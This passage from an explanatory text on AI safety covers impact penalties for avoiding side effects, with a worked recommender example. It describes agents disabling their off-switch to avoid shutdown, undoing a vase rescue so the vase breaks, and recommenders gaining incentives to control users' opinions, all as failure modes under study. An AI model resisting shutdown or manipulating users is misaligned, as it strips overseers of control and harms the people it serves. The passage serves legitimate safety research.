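Σ |*Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) − *Q*ᵢ(*s*, do nothing)|

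divided by a scaling term. The idea is that an agent which stays able to pursue many arbitrary goals probably also stays able to pursue the right one, once its designers have worked out what that is. In small grid worlds, five random reward functions were enough. The weight matters, though. When it was above 1, the agent never finished its task by reaching the goal, because finishing ended the episode and with it every other opportunity.

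The penalty counts gains in ability as well as losses. Preventing an expected shutdown would make an agent more able to achieve its goals, so a penalty on losses alone would not discourage it. But Krakovna and colleagues point out that penalising gains can also hinder desirable changes.

Both methods need a baseline for comparison, and each obvious choice has a drawback:

| Baseline | What can go wrong |
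| --- | --- |
| The starting state | The agent takes sushi off a conveyor belt to stop a customer from eating it |
| What would have happened if the agent had never acted | The agent rescues a vase from the belt, collects its reward, then puts the vase back so that it breaks |
| What would have happened if the agent had done nothing at this step | The agent pays too little for effects that appear later |

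Turner and colleagues illustrate the last problem with an agent that will be shut down unless it disables its off-switch within two steps. Suppose the auxiliary reward is 1 for every step the agent stays on, and each step counts 0.996 times as much as the one before. Disabling the switch now is worth 250. Doing nothing now is worth 249, because the agent could still disable the switch at the next step. The penalty for disabling the switch is therefore only 1, even though doing so lets the agent earn 250 instead of being shut down.

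To correct this, the agent has to simulate what would happen if it did nothing afterwards. Turner and colleagues gave their planning agents a perfect model of the environment and had them look nine steps ahead. The full method got the best outcome in all five test environments. A model-free learning version disabled the off-switch unless the penalty was strong enough to also prevent the agent from finishing its tasks. Krakovna and colleagues likewise used a perfect model to simulate the agent doing nothing.

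Impact penalties thus save designers from listing every possible harm, but the agent still needs a model of what its actions cause. If a recommender's model has no link from posts to opinions, it will calculate no penalty for inflaming them. Doing nothing can also be a misleading baseline. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a car on a winding road, where doing nothing leads to a crash. Measured against the crash, spilling coffee in the car incurs no penalty.

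Later work reduced some of the drawbacks. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) reports that preserving the agent's ability to pursue a single random goal was enough to avoid many side effects in larger simulated worlds. But *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) concluded that important problems remained. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) lists three problems with the original form of attainable utility preservation. The agent has to compute the best achievable value for every auxiliary goal, there is no principled way to choose the weight, and there is no guaranteed limit on how often the agent will violate a safety constraint.

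### One case under three methods

We can compare indifference, impact penalties and explicit rewards using the recommender from the start of this section. The impact penalty is 0.4 for each user whose opinion differs from what it would have been after an apolitical post. The explicit penalty is 0.4 for each user who ends up heated, whatever the cause. We also add a third kind of post that calms heated users and gets clicks with probability 0.45.

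For a calm user, a political post is now worth 0.70 − 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.46 under either penalty, so the recommender shows the apolitical post. The penalties differ when the news has already heated a user. A political post gets 0.8 clicks from that user and doesn't change their opinion, so the impact penalty subtracts nothing. Under the explicit penalty, the political post is worth 0.4, less than the calming post's 0.45.

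| Method | Shown to a calm user | Shown to a user heated by the news | What the designers must supply |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Indifference | Political post | Political post | The variable to protect and a default |
| Impact penalty | Apolitical post | Political post | A default, a measure of change and a weight |
| Explicit penalty | Apolitical post | Calming post | A value for every opinion |

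The explicit penalty gives the best result if heated opinions are bad. But it also gives the recommender an incentive to control what users think, which the designers wanted to avoid when they could not say which opinions were right. An impact penalty has a milder version of this problem. Carey points out that it creates an instrumental control incentive on the protected variable, because the agent gains by keeping that variable near its baseline. He recommends path-specific objectives when designers are worried about deliberate manipulation but can accept drift, and impact penalties when they know how the variable should behave and want to prevent drift from any source.

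The methods also require different evidence. A path-specific objective depends on what the same user would have done under two different actions, which experiments often cannot reveal. Carey notes that an impact penalty can instead compare the distribution of opinions under two policies, which designers can measure by showing different posts to two random groups. But this comparison can miss changes that cancel out. If half the users were calm and half were heated, and a post switched every user to the other state, the distribution would stay the same.

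Designers can combine indifference with a penalty. If the recommender gets no credit for clicks caused by heated opinions, a political post is worth 0.55 before any penalty instead of 0.70. A penalty of 0.09 per changed opinion is then enough to make the recommender choose the apolitical post for calm users, whereas a penalty alone has to exceed 0.33. The penalty can be smaller because it has to outweigh only the political post's ordinary appeal, not the extra clicks from heated opinions. This leaves more room for error when a designer is unsure how large a penalty to set.

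If the designers don't know that posts affect opinions, they won't mark opinions as delicate or attach a penalty to them. A general impact penalty could still restrain the recommender if the recommender has learned about the link and its auxiliary goals depend on users' opinions. If the recommender hasn't learned about the link, neither kind of penalty changes its choice.
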